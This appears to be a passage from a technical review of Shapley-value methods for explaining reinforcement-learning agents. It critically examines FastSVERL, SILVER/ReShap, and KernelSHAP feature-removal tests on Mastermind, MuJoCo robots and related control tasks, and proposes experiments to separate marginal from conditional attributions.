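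An exact explanation averages over the states for every coalition of the $n$ inputs, so the computation grows as $2^n$ times the number of states. The largest game studied has 36 inputs and at least $2.8\times10^{11}$ states, which makes that product at least $1.9\times10^{22}$. FastSVERL does nearly all of its computation during training. Afterwards, one run of the second network gives every input's attribution for one action.

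### Predicting the action from part of the state

The first network learns as follows:

1. Take a state $X$ that the agent met while following its policy.
2. Pick an action $a$ and a coalition $S$ at random.
3. Replace the absent inputs with a placeholder value that never occurs in real states.
4. Adjust the network so that its output moves towards $\pi(a\mid X)$, the probability that the full policy gives to $a$.

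Over many repetitions this minimises

$$L_1=\mathbb{E}_{X\sim p^\pi}\,\mathbb{E}_{a}\,\mathbb{E}_{S}\bigl[\pi(a\mid X)-\hat\pi(a\mid X_S)\bigr]^2$$

where $p^\pi$ is the steady-state distribution and $\hat\pi$ is the masked network. Like Frye and colleagues' surrogate, the masked network learns to read the placeholder as "unknown". Beechey and Şimşek found that large placeholder values made training unstable, so they chose values close to the real ones.

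The road-sign car shows why the best masked network returns the conditional average. Suppose the car passes the signs (right, 10), (left, 2) and (right, 2) equally often and always follows the arrow. A network given only "2 miles" has to return the same number $q$ for the second sign, where the probability of turning left is 1, and the third, where it is 0. The total error $(1-q)^2+(0-q)^2$ is smallest at $q=\tfrac12$, the average of the two probabilities.

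The same argument applies to any group of states that share the known values, so the best single output for the group is its mean. Because states appear in training as often as the policy visits them, this mean equals $v_a(S)$, and there is no need to model the distribution of the absent inputs.

### From averages to Shapley values

The second network, $\hat\phi$, takes a full state and an action and returns one number per input. It minimises

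$$L_2=\mathbb{E}_{X\sim p^\pi}\,\mathbb{E}_{a}\,\mathbb{E}_{S}\Bigl[v_a(S)-v_a(\emptyset)-\sum_{i\in S}\hat\phi_i(X,a)\Bigr]^2$$

with $v_a(S)$ supplied by the masked network and coalitions drawn in proportion to the Shapley kernel. This is KernelSHAP's regression, except that one network learns the answers for all states together. The loss leaves out the empty and full coalitions, so the attributions need not have the right sum. A correction restores it:

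$$\phi_i=\hat\phi_i+\frac1n\Bigl(\pi(a\mid x)-v_a(\emptyset)-\sum_{j}\hat\phi_j\Bigr)$$

At the sign (left, 2), the probability of turning left is 1/3 when neither input is known, 1 when only the direction is known, 1/2 when only the distance is known, and 1 when both are known. The best fit to the two single-input coalitions gives 2/3 to direction and 1/6 to distance. These add up to 5/6, but the total to distribute is 2/3, so the correction subtracts 1/12 from each. The results are the exact Shapley values, which round to 0.58 for direction and 0.08 for distance.

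Shifting every input's value by the same amount is correct because the kernel depends only on a coalition's size and so treats all inputs alike. But when the second network is imperfect, the correction also spreads that network's error evenly across the inputs, so an input whose true value is zero can be given a nonzero value.

The same pair of networks can explain the agent's predicted return if the target is that prediction instead of the action probability. Outcomes are harder to explain because $v(S)$ is then the return the agent would collect if it saw only part of one chosen state. Learning this separately for each coalition would take $2^n$ learning problems per state. Beechey and Şimşek instead train one network that takes the chosen state and the coalition as extra inputs, but they have no proof that it converges to the right values.

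### From 53 states to 280 billion

Most of the experiments use Mastermind, a game in which the agent guesses a hidden code. After each guess, it learns how many letters are in the right place and how many are correct but misplaced. Its inputs are the letters and clues from all guesses so far. The agent is a deep Q-network (DQN), which estimates the return of each action to choose the best one.

With two-letter codes, two possible letters and two guesses, there are 8 inputs and 53 states, few enough to calculate every exact value. Over 20 runs, the mean squared errors of the masked network, the outcome network and the outcome Shapley values all fell below 0.01. The errors were larger when a network learned from another network's estimates instead of exact values. For a probability, a squared error of 0.01 means a typical error of 0.1, which is more than the 0.08 that distance receives in the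 road-sign example. Weak inputs can therefore still be ranked wrongly when the mean squared error is below 0.01.

Errors were also low on a seven-square grid with two inputs and on a Mastermind game with 15 inputs and over 100,000 states. That game was the largest for which Beechey and Şimşek could calculate exact values for behaviour and predictions.

To see how the amount of training needed grows, they used grids with more dimensions, where $n$ coordinates with $l$ positions each give $l^n$ states. The number of updates needed to reach a loss of 0.01 grew roughly as a power of the number of states. For a fixed number of states, adding inputs made little difference. The masked network needed more updates than the Shapley network.

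They then trained on three much larger Mastermind games, with four-letter codes from a three-letter alphabet. The table gives the results for behaviour, averaged over 10 runs.

| Guesses allowed | Inputs | States (at least) | Masked network: updates, final loss | Shapley network: updates, final loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 24 | $4.3\times10^{7}$ | 1.10 million, 0.0038 | 0.73 million, 0.0013 |
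| 5 | 30 | $3.5\times10^{9}$ | 1.29 million, 0.0036 | 0.78 million, 0.0010 |
| 6 | 36 | $2.8\times10^{11}$ | 1.18 million, 0.0037 | 0.71 million, 0.0019 |

The amount of computation barely changes while the number of states grows more than 6,000-fold. The agent may meet very few of those states, however, so this may be less of an improvement over the grid results than it looks. There are only 81 possible codes, and an agent that never explores plays the same game every time it faces the same code. With six guesses, it can face at most 406 different boards, counting the empty one and up to five more for each code. The large games therefore show that computation stays manageable with many inputs, but they provide much less evidence about a policy that visits billions of different states.

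The losses also look small partly because they average over 81 actions. If the agent always picks a single action, a network that returned zero for every action would have a loss of only 1/81, or 0.012.

Beechey and Şimşek did not tune the settings or compare FastSVERL with other methods. All the test problems have discrete states, unlike the Hopper or a robot arm.

### An explanation of one guess

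Exact values are unavailable for the large games, so Beechey and Şimşek look at an example from the six-guess game. The agent has made four guesses and is about to play CCCB:

| Guess | Letters | Right place | Misplaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | AACA | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | CCCC | 3 | 0 |
| 3 | CBCC | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | BCCC | 2 | 2 |

Guesses 2 to 4 get the most credit, and guess 1 gets almost none. Beechey and Şimşek find this logical because guesses 2 to 4 show that the code consists of one B and three Cs, which makes guess 1 redundant.

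The first guess isn't redundant, because guesses 2 to 4 leave two possible codes, CCCB and CCBC. Only the first guess rules out CCBC, since its clues put a C in third place. An agent that forgot that guess would have to choose between the two codes at random.

The attributions could still be correct. A conditional value measures information, and the agent's later guesses depend on the first clues, so those guesses may reveal what the clues were. But the reason given for the attributions is wrong. Similarly, Beechey and colleagues found a convincing reason for taxi values that they had accidentally swapped.

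The unused guess slots also get almost no credit, which Beechey and Şimşek take as a sign that the method satisfies the null-player condition. They say the optimal policy never needs those slots. If so, the slots are empty in every state the agent acts in, and their exact Shapley values are zero whether or not the policy depends on them. The example would then show only that the networks learned to ignore constant inputs.

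### Using old data

Sometimes the agent can no longer be run, and the only data are records from its training, when earlier versions of the policy chose its actions. These records contain states in different proportions from those the final policy would produce. If the road-sign car used to pass the sign (right, 2) but no longer does, including the old trips would lower the distance's attribution at the sign (left, 2) from 0.25 towards 0.08.

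The standard remedy, importance sampling, multiplies each record's loss by how much more often the new policy visits that state than the old data do. Those frequencies are unknown, so Beechey and Şimşek use the ratio of action probabilities instead:

$$w_t=\frac{\pi(a_t\mid x_t)}{\pi_t(a_t\mid x_t)}$$

where $\pi_t$ is the policy that took action $a_t$ in state $x_t$. This ratio does not do the same job. The loss depends on the state and not on the action that followed it, and the average weight in any state $x$ is

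$$\sum_a \pi_t(a\mid x)\,\frac{\pi(a\mid x)}{\pi_t(a\mid x)}=1$$

as long as the old policy sometimes tried every action the new one uses. With unlimited data, the weights therefore change nothing and the old proportions remain.

The experiments partly support this. On the seven-square grid, the plain weights gave larger errors than no weights, as expected if they only add noise. Weights rescaled to sum to 1 within each batch gave smaller errors than no weights, both on the grid and in the smallest Mastermind game, though in Mastermind the error was still larger than with fresh data. The rescaled weights probably act as a filter on a finite data set. An agent that seldom explores leaves few records of actions its old policy did not favor, so most records from states where the two policies differ get a weight near zero. This may help, but it does not guarantee that the remaining states are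 in the right proportions. Where a simulator is available, recording new states under the final policy is safer.

### Following a policy as it learns

Because both networks learn by small updates, they can train alongside the agent. Beechey and Şimşek tried this in the smallest Mastermind game, updating the explanation networks between 1 and 50 times for each policy update. With 1 or 2 updates, the error of the prediction attributions jumped when the agent's return rose sharply, because the explanations still described the previous policy. With 10 or 50 updates, the error stayed fairly low throughout training. An engineer could use this method to watch which inputs matter as training proceeds, but the explanation networks would need far more updates than the policy.

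### Sampling instead of a masked network

Beechey and Şimşek also propose a version without the masked network. Each time training the Shapley network requires $v_a(S)$, this version uses a single sample instead, which is the policy's probability $\pi(a\mid X')$ in a recorded state $X'$ with the same known inputs. One sample is a poor estimate, but the errors average out. They raise the loss by an amount that does not depend on the attributions, so the attributions that minimize it stay the same.

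In the smallest Mastermind game, this version halved the total training time and matched the accuracy of training on exact values. It saved little time when explaining outcomes, because most of that time is spent on other steps.

Learning conditional explanations from an agent's experience depends on finding other recorded states that match the known inputs. With continuous readings, the only match for a state would usually be the state itself, and the inputs would then receive equal attributions, as Sundararajan and Najmi warned.

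The masked network can still have the same problem. If each joint angle occurs only once in the data, a network with enough capacity could memorise the action for each angle and drive $L_1$ to zero, which again leads to equal shares. The network gives sensible averages only if it treats similar angles alike. FastSVERL thus replaces an explicit model of the states with an assumption about how the network generalises. Measuring $L_1$ on held-out states would reveal memorising.

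Beechey and Şimşek acknowledge that continuous states remain difficult because recorded experience covers them sparsely. They suggest learning a model of the state distribution.

### Errors that the losses hide

Both losses weight states by how often they occur. If a robot stumbles once in 10,000 steps, an error of 0.5 in every action's probability then adds only 0.000025 to $L_1$. That is less than a hundredth of the final losses in the large Mastermind games. Yet the stumble may be the state an engineer most wants explained. One could record extra stumbles for training and give each a smaller weight to keep the proportions correct.

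Errors in the masked network's output carry over to the attributions. On the original two-sign route, each input gets 0.25 for the right turn at the first sign. If the network returned 0.8 instead of 1 when given only the distance, direction would get 0.35 and distance 0.15, which still sum to 0.5.

For large problems, we cannot tell from either loss how large such errors are. The minimum of $L_1$ is unknown, as is that of Frye and colleagues' score. Beechey and Şimşek write that a Shapley loss of zero would show only that the second network had learned to explain the first network's estimates. $L_2$ generally cannot reach zero, because when inputs interact, no set of single-input numbers adds up to $v_a(S)$ for every coalition. Some loss therefore remains even at the exact Shapley values.

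It is easy to check that the masked network reproduces the policy when every input is visible and returns the average action probabilities when every input is hidden. But these two cases determine only the sum of the Shapley values. When only some inputs are visible, an engineer can compare the network's output with the policy's average output over recorded states that have nearly the same values for those inputs. This is practical when only one or two inputs are visible.

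FastSVERL, like other surrogate methods, never runs the policy on a mixed state, so the policy's off-distribution outputs cannot add to these errors.

### SILVER and ReShap: the formula and the calculation

*From Explainability to Interpretability* (Li, Siddique and Cao, 2025) gives the conditional formula but does not describe such an estimate. It uses attributions to build a simple substitute for a trained policy, a method later named SILVER. The method groups states with similar attributions, finds states on the border between two groups, and fits a line through them. The paper takes its conditional definition of $v(S)$ from Frye and colleagues and the first SVERL paper. Its two test problems, a cart with a pole and a car in a valley, have continuous states, so counting exact matches would not work. For the calculation, the paper refers only to the general Shapley formula, which does not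 specify $v$.

*Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (Qian, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) extends the method to two Atari video games. A convolutional network reduces the screen to 16 numbers, the inputs to be explained. The policy then labels each border state with the action it would take there. *ReShap* (Qian, Guo and Zhao, 2026) keeps the attributions but fits the substitute policy to all recorded states.

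Both papers repeat the conditional formula, and *ReShap* warns that crude masking can produce out-of-distribution states and unreliable attributions. But their method sections do not specify a SHAP explainer, background data or a way to estimate the distribution of the absent inputs. *ReShap*'s algorithm gives the whole calculation in one line, which applies "SHAP" to the policy and the state. At the same step, Qian and colleagues refer to an equation that locates the borders between groups and does not define Shapley values.

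The missing step matters because the 16 inputs are continuous, so the stated formula would need something like a masked network or a model of the inputs. Neither method includes training one. The researchers most likely used a standard explainer from the SHAP package, such as KernelExplainer. If so, the results are marginal values, and the policy was run on combinations of the 16 numbers that may not match any screen. The papers are not enough to confirm which explainer was used, and only the code, which both link to, could settle it.

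The attributions that Qian and colleagues list also don't match the formula in their paper. In one state, a single input has an attribution of 362.5, and the attributions of all 16 inputs add up to about 253. By the efficiency condition, the explained output must then be about 253 above its average. The output in that formula is either an action's probability, which can differ from its average by at most 1, or the chosen action's number, which can differ by at most 17 because the two games have 9 and 18 actions. Neither marginal nor conditional values could add up to 253 for these outputs. The explainer presumably received some other output, such as the raw scores from which the network chooses an action.

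The substitute policies' performance is weak evidence that the attributions are correct. In the 2025 version, the attributions determine which border states are used in the fit (36 for the game with nine actions), but the original policy supplies the correct labels. Fitting the same models to 36 randomly chosen states would show whether the attributions helped. In *ReShap*, the fit doesn't use the attributions, so a substitute could copy the policy perfectly even if every attribution were wrong.

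*ReShap* also reports attributions for a simulated lunar lander, whose eight inputs have physical meanings. Vertical velocity ranks first under all three training methods, which makes sense because the craft has to land softly, but marginal and conditional values could both give that ranking. In the two Atari games, one of the three policies takes the same action in every recorded state, and its attributions are close to zero. Either definition should give that result if the explained output is the chosen action.

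A small experiment would distinguish marginal from conditional explanations. The policy receives an exact copy of an input it relies on, but ignores the copy. A marginal explainer gives the copy zero credit in every state, whereas a conditional one gives it the same credit as the original.

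## Six simulated control tasks: KernelSHAP importance against loss of return

An engineer can test an attribution by removing the input and measuring how well the controller performs without it. Engelhardt and colleagues did this in 2024 with KernelSHAP on six simulated machines. One is a lunar lander that has to touch down safely, and the other five are jointed robots in the physics simulator MuJoCo that have to move forward as fast as they can. The policies take 8 to 27 inputs and output 2 to 8 engine thrusts or joint torques. They were trained with two methods for continuous actions, TD3 and TQC. TD3 is a successor to DDPG, the method used for the lever-moving arm, and TQC estimates a whole distribution of returns instead of only the average.

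### Sampling error and bias

Before removing anything, Engelhardt and colleagues compared attributions computed from 1 to 100 background rows with those computed from 1,000. With random rows, the error shrank roughly as $1/\sqrt B$, with fitted exponents from −0.44 for the Ant to −0.60 for the Swimmer. At 100 rows, the fitted error was 2 to 9 times lower with cluster centres than with random rows. Clustering also made the error fall faster on every task except the Ant.

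Each $v(S)$ is an average, so its error depends on how much the outputs vary and how many rows there are, not directly on the number of inputs. This is why so few rows can suffice for machines with so many inputs, a result they found surprising.

They judge five rows to be enough by a lenient standard, that the error should be smaller than the spread of the attributions. Ranking the inputs takes more precision. For the Hopper, the fitted error with five random rows is about 0.22 standard deviations of the action, while the importances of its inputs lie roughly between 0 and 0.4. *An empirical study of the effect of background data size* (Yuan, Liu and colleagues, 2022) found a similar problem with a neural network trained on hospital records. Rankings changed from one random background set to another, and the inputs in the middle of the ranking were the least stable.

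More rows remove sampling error, but they can't remove a bias caused by correlated inputs. The cart with two tilt sensors shows the difference. Take the amplifying policy, $5x_1-4x_2$, and draw $B$ background rows at random from the two real states. If a share $p$ of the rows is (1, 1), the attributions in that state are

$$\phi_1=10(1-p),\qquad \phi_2=-8(1-p)$$

The typical error in $\phi_1$ with $B$ rows is $5/\sqrt B$, or 0.5 with 100 rows and 0.16 with 1,000. A plot of this error would follow the same $1/\sqrt B$ line that Engelhardt and colleagues found. But $\phi_1$ converges to 5, while the conditional value is 0.5. Adding rows doesn't reduce this gap of 4.5, and a comparison with a 1,000-row reference can't reveal it because the reference has the same gap.

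### Comparing importance with lost return

The second experiment needed one importance score per input, although every input has a separate attribution for each action in each state. Let $\phi_{j,i}^{(k)}$ be the attribution of input $j$ to action $i$ in state $k$, and $\sigma_i$ the standard deviation of action $i$. For $A$ actions and $K$ states, Engelhardt and colleagues define

$$\mathrm{FI}_j=\frac1A\sum_{i=1}^{A}\frac{1}{\sigma_i}\left(\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\bigl|\phi_{j,i}^{(k)}\bigr|\right)$$

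The absolute values stop positive and negative attributions from cancelling as a motor swings back and forth. Dividing by $\sigma_i$ puts all actions on the same scale.

They computed each input's importance score from 1,000 states, with 1,000 background rows. Then, for each input, they ran each policy for 100 more episodes with that input held at its average over those states. If the score predicts the loss of return, holding a more important input fixed should leave a lower return, so the correlation between importance and remaining return should be close to −1.

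| Task | Inputs | Actions | Method | Normal return | Correlation | Rough 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 8 | 2 | TD3 | 354 | −0.909 | −0.98 to −0.57 |
| LunarLander | 8 | 2 | TQC | 279 | −0.829 | −0.97 to −0.30 |
| Walker2d | 17 | 6 | TD3 | 4,470 | −0.687 | −0.88 to −0.31 |
| Ant | 27 | 8 | TD3 | 5,967 | −0.557 | −0.77 to −0.22 |
| HalfCheetah | 17 | 6 | TQC | 12,098 | −0.530 | −0.81 to −0.07 |
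| Hopper | 11 | 3 | TQC | 3,660 | −0.036 | −0.62 to 0.58 |

The intervals come from the standard Fisher transformation, which treats a machine's inputs as independent draws, so they are only approximate. They are wide because each correlation is computed from 8 to 27 points. The Hopper's interval includes the correlations for the Ant and the HalfCheetah, so the data don't clearly distinguish the Hopper from those two, though they do distinguish it from the Swimmer.

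Sampling error is unlikely to explain the Hopper's result. Extrapolating the fitted curve to 1,000 random rows gives an error of about 0.015, far too small to substantially reorder importances that range up to about 0.4.

### The Hopper, the Swimmer and removing several inputs

Holding any one of the Hopper's 11 inputs at its average caused a drastic fall in return. The size of the fall varied so little between inputs that this alone pushes its correlation with importance towards zero.

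To test whether the task requires all 11 inputs, Engelhardt and colleagues trained new Hopper agents, each with one input set to zero from the start. None matched the original, but most reached a return of around 3,000, about four fifths of the normal level. The exceptions were the agents without the thigh angle, the torso angle or the angular velocity of the foot. So for most inputs, the collapse happened because the original network had never learned to do without the input. The new agents either didn't need the missing reading or inferred it from the others.

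Walking robots can infer a good deal about missing sensor readings from their other inputs. Humanoid walking policies usually receive inertial readings, which describe the body's tilt and rotation. *Blind Dexterity* (2026) describes a policy that keeps a real humanoid on its feet when pushed, although its only sensor measurements come from the joints. A second network, trained alongside the policy, estimates the inertial readings from the same inputs. Both networks did much worse without the previous action as an input.

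Without the angle of its front tip, the Swimmer failed in a different way, with episodes that were either very good or very bad. Its average return does not show this split. Engelhardt and colleagues explain that the tip's angular velocity is zero at both ends of its swing, so the velocity does not indicate which side the tip is on. The return is good if the policy's action suits the tip's actual side, but otherwise the machine comes to a standstill.

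They also report that removing several inputs together often caused a complete breakdown, even when removing each one alone had done little harm. Redundant inputs would produce this pattern. If the cart's policy averages its two sensors, the force halves but still points the right way when one sensor is stuck at 0, and there is no force when both are. But an unstable robot without redundant inputs could behave similarly if it can tolerate one small error in its torques but falls over after two. Engelhardt and colleagues give no figures for these combinations, so we can't tell from their report which explanation is right.

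A low importance score is therefore weak grounds for dropping an input, and theory supports this caution. According to *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (2025), a small average attribution justifies removing an input only when computed over an "extended distribution", which draws each input separately and so includes the impossible combinations. Suppose the cart's policy returns 8 at (1, −1) and 10 at (−1, 1). By the formula for the cart, sensor 1 then gets zero credit in both real states. But if sensor 1 jams at +1 while the pole leans left, the policy receives (1, −1) and the cart pushes right with a force of 8.

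### What the removal test says about independence

The correlations between importance and loss of return are very weak evidence about whether KernelSHAP's independence assumption does harm, because the removal test makes the same assumption. For example, when the test holds the thigh angle at its average but lets the thigh's angular velocity vary, the policy's inputs describe a thigh that rotates while its angle stays fixed, which never happens in the simulation.

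For a linear policy, the overlap is exact, as it was in the loan-default test. Setting an input to its average removes exactly its KernelSHAP attribution from the action, however strongly the inputs are correlated. The importance score is then the average size of the resulting error in the action, measured on normal states. The experiment therefore tests only how the return responds to errors of different sizes, which is a property of the machine.

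The amplifying cart's attributions passed a similar test on a single action and would do reasonably well on this one too. With sensor 2 stuck at 0, the cart pushes the right way with five times the normal force, and with sensor 1 stuck at 0, it pushes the wrong way. KernelSHAP's importances of 5 and 4 correctly indicate that both faults are serious, but they still don't explain the cart's normal behaviour.

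The test is also unfair to conditional values. If a policy reads only sensor 1, fixing sensor 2 changes nothing, as KernelSHAP's (1, 0) predicts. The conditional values (0.5, 0.5) would fail the test, but they are not meant to predict the effect of a stuck sensor. Engelhardt and colleagues computed no conditional values and did not vary the correlation between inputs, so neither their strong result for the Swimmer nor their weak result for the Hopper is evidence of how correlation affects KernelSHAP. However, in five of the six tasks, KernelSHAP gives a moderate to good indication of how much return the machine would lose if one reading froze at its average.

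Other tests have the same limitation. *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a common way to score explanations, which is to remove the supposedly critical inputs and measure the lost performance. *XRL-Bench* (Xiong, Hu and colleagues, 2024) replaces inputs with reference values such as zero and checks whether the policy still chooses the same action. This test doesn't use the return, but it still gives the policy states that may be impossible.

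### Rival explanations for the weak correlations

Engelhardt and colleagues suspect that the correlation is weaker for unstable machines. In the episodes they watched where removing an input with low KernelSHAP importance had been disastrous, the robot had always fallen over or reached a posture that ends the episode. The Hopper, which falls easily, and the Swimmer, which can't fall, fit this explanation better than the other tasks do. The lunar lander has the second strongest correlation even though it can crash. HalfCheetah has the second weakest even though its episodes never end early, but it can still land on its back and stop making progress.

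Shapley values include interactions between inputs and divide them among the inputs involved, so their suggestion that SHAP can't handle interactions isn't quite right. Suppose a policy multiplies two independent inputs that are each +1 or −1. In the state (1, 1), each input gets an attribution of ½, but fixing either at its average of 0 reduces the output from 1 to 0. The output therefore changes by twice the input's attribution, even though the inputs are uncorrelated.

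An input's influence on the action also differs from its influence on the return, as in the road-sign car example, and the importance score increases the difference by averaging over both action dimensions and states. An input that shifts one of the Ant's eight torques by 0.4 standard deviations and doesn't affect the other seven scores only 0.05, even if that torque keeps the robot upright. An input that matters only just before a fall also scores low, because such moments are rare among 1,000 random states.

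Correlated inputs are another possible explanation, which Engelhardt and colleagues do not discuss. They could distort the importance score because KernelSHAP can evaluate the network in impossible states, where its outputs are arbitrary. They could also distort the loss of return, because a policy may still work without an input that others duplicate. Both effects are plausible for the Hopper, but so are the other explanations.

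### Newer tests on control policies

*IMPACT-VLA* (Kim and Park, 2026) directly tested the difference between action and outcome. Kim and Park studied a robot-arm policy that reads two cameras, its own joint state and a written instruction. They split each of 30 simulated tasks into three to six phases and treated each combination of phase and input type as a player, such as the wrist camera during the first phase. To find $v(S)$, they reran the whole task with the absent players replaced, mostly by average images or readings, and recorded whether the robot succeeded.

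They then removed the top-ranked players one after another and scored each ranking by how much success dropped, with higher scores meaning larger drops. Their ranking scored 0.810, a ranking by immediate change in the action scored 0.670, and a random ranking scored 0.278. The inputs that change the action most are therefore not always the ones that success depends on. The comparison somewhat favours their method because the score uses the same replacements as the attributions.

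Kim and Park also found overlap between phases. Among 1,046 pairs of players that seemed redundant, the later player added 0.025 to the success rate when the earlier one was present and 0.082 when it was missing. They had selected the pairs for this pattern, which exaggerates the contrast, but a smaller set retested on fresh runs still showed redundancy on average. The rankings also depended on what replaced the removed inputs. Those based on average, grey, blurred and noisy inputs had correlations of 0.73 to 0.82 with one another. None of the four replacements depends on the inputs that remain, so the experiment did not measure conditional values.

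Bezold and colleagues compared SHAP with gradients, which measure how much the action changes when one input changes slightly. On their compressed-air controller, the two methods mostly agreed that system pressure and the first demand forecast matter most. But gradients also treat the inputs separately, changing one while holding the others fixed, so we can't conclude from this agreement that doing so is safe.

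Studies that compute both marginal and conditional values for a control task are scarce. One is by Li, Shan and colleagues (2025), in *SHAP-Guided Kernel Actor-Critic for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*. They explain the agent's estimate of its return, which they build from similarities between the current state and stored ones. This form lets them calculate both kinds of average without generating replacement states. (Their abstract swaps the labels "on-manifold" and "off-manifold", but the equations have them right.)

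| Task | Return with marginal values | Return with conditional values |
|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −139.8 | −141.9 |
| BipedalWalker | 279.2 | 275.7 |
| Ant, with 105 inputs | 962.0 | 971.0 |

The returns were nearly equal, but the attributions differed. On the pendulum, one input often dominated the marginal values, while the conditional values were more even and were largest for the sine and cosine. Li, Shan and colleagues regard the conditional pattern as more informative. But evenness is not evidence of accuracy, because conditional values tend to spread credit over related inputs whatever the network does.

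Another weakness of the comparison is that Li, Shan and colleagues use the attributions during training to decide how much weight each input gets when the policy compares states. The marginal and conditional values therefore describe different trained agents, and some of the difference between the values may come from the agents. The equal returns also do not show that the two explanations are equally good. On the Ant, a version that used no attributions reached 954, so the choice of attributions had little effect on the return.

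### An experiment to separate the explanations

One could start by changing how a policy responds to disagreeing sensors without changing its behaviour. The trained Hopper could have two simulated encoders for its thigh angle, $s_1$ and $s_2$, and its network could receive the combination $t\,s_1+(1-t)\,s_2$. As long as the encoders agree, this equals the true angle for every $t$, so the robot's movement, its stability and the link between its actions and its return don't depend on $t$. If KernelSHAP's importances change between $t=0.5$ and $t=5$, the change must come from states where the encoders disagree. The conditional values should not change.

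This would show how far correlation can distort the scores. Four further steps would help to find out what happens in the ordinary Hopper:

1. On recorded states, hold each input at its average and measure the change in the action. The return plays no part here, so a mismatch with the importance score would point to interactions or to erratic outputs in impossible states.
2. Run the robot with a policy that was trained to predict the original's average action without the missing input. A version of the masked network of Beechey and Şimşek for continuous actions could do this. If the return recovers, the impossible states had caused the damage. If it stays low, the robot probably needed the information, though an average action can also be a poor one.
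3. Repeat the removals with the simulated robot in a harness that stops it from falling. If the correlation between importance and return improves, instability was part of the problem.
4. Compute Shapley values with the return itself as $v(S)$, which Engelhardt and colleagues left for later because of the cost. If these predict the losses much better than the action-based scores do under the same replacements, the gap between action and outcome was to blame.

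Each step should cover several networks trained from different random seeds, because two agents that hop equally well may rely on different inputs. The 2024 correlations appear to come from one trained agent per task.
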